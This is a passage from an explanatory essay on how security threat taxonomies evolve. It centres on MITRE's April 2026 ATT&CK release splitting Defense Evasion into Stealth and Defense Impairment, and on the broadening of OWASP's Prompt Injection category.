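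A test outside the OWASP lists revealed many more gaps. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026), a version of Popchanovska and colleagues' study of responses to incidents, reports that 37% to 42% of the labels in each of three databases fell into subcategories that the researchers had added. Responses such as lawsuits and denials were not new, however, so most of this gap comes from the change in scope.

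### Why MITRE split one of ATT&CK's main tactics

Even an old list with plenty of incident data can keep changing, which suggests that ignorance is not the main cause of changes between versions. The first version of ATT&CK dates from 2013, and the list includes only techniques that real attackers have used. The April 2026 release covered 178 hacking groups and 59 campaigns, yet in that release MITRE split Defense Evasion, one of the tactics in its matrix for company networks, into Stealth and Defense Impairment.

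The old tactic covered anything an attacker did to avoid being stopped. MITRE now separates these actions into Stealth, where attackers hide what they do or make it look normal, and Defense Impairment, where they break security mechanisms. The two call for different responses, since a security team has to search for hidden activity but repair broken mechanisms.

MITRE had been considering the change for at least a year. In slides from March 2025, Lusty called Defense Evasion "really big" and asked, "Can we tear it apart?" Allison Henao and Alice Koeninger of MITRE later wrote that the tactic had become "something of a catch-all", with more than 40 techniques. They explained, in a passage quoted in *The Kill Chain Rises from the Dead* (Howard, 2026), that a behavior was put there if it was close to evasion, whatever the attacker was actually doing.

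Cat Self, also of MITRE, gave a more basic reason at the ATT&CKcon conference in October 2025. A tactic is supposed to be an attacker's goal at some stage, but attackers try to evade defenses throughout an attack. *MITRE ATT&CK is Deprecating a Tactic*, by the security software vendor D3 Security, also describes how the team used its records. The team reviewed all 269 recorded examples of attackers modifying the Windows registry, a store of system settings, and found that they almost always did so as a means to another goal. It therefore proposed deleting registry modification as a technique.

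MITRE changed its matrix because its many examples had outgrown the category, which is a sign of accumulated knowledge more than of ignorance. As D3 Security's *MITRE ATT&CK v19 Drops April 28* (2026) points out, "No adversary changed their behavior on April 28," the day v19 was released.

Other changes in the same release do reflect new technology, such as a technique covering attackers' use of public AI services to research their targets. Another new technique, Generate Content, applies whether a person or an AI system produces the material. Defining techniques by behavior lets ATT&CK cover new tools without adding a category for each.

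Some practitioners think security experts exaggerate how much attackers' methods change. In a talk listed in MITRE's *ATT&CKcon 6.0* (2025), Brian Donohue of the security company Red Canary argued that attackers have relied on the same small set of techniques for years. He blamed the impression of constant change on new technology, gaps in what defenders can see and an obsession with novelty. His argument fits the record for ordinary software better than it fits AI agents, for which familiar patterns of attack have had much less time to develop.

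The April revision of ATT&CK was small by the measures used for OWASP. The matrix for company networks went from 14 tactics to 15. Thirteen of the original tactics kept their names and the other was split in two, so all 14 survived by lineage. MITRE also published a crosswalk, a table that links the old techniques to their new places, so security teams don't have to guess. Most techniques kept their identification numbers, and some now appear under both new tactics because an attacker may hide and break defenses at the same time.

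Retention would not have revealed the problem that led to the split, because Defense Evasion kept its name between versions while it filled up with loosely related techniques. Prompt Injection could grow in the same way, since OWASP has already widened it to include attacks through images and audio. Publishing the number of distinct attack methods in each category with every edition would reveal such growth before a category becomes too broad to help defenders decide what to do.
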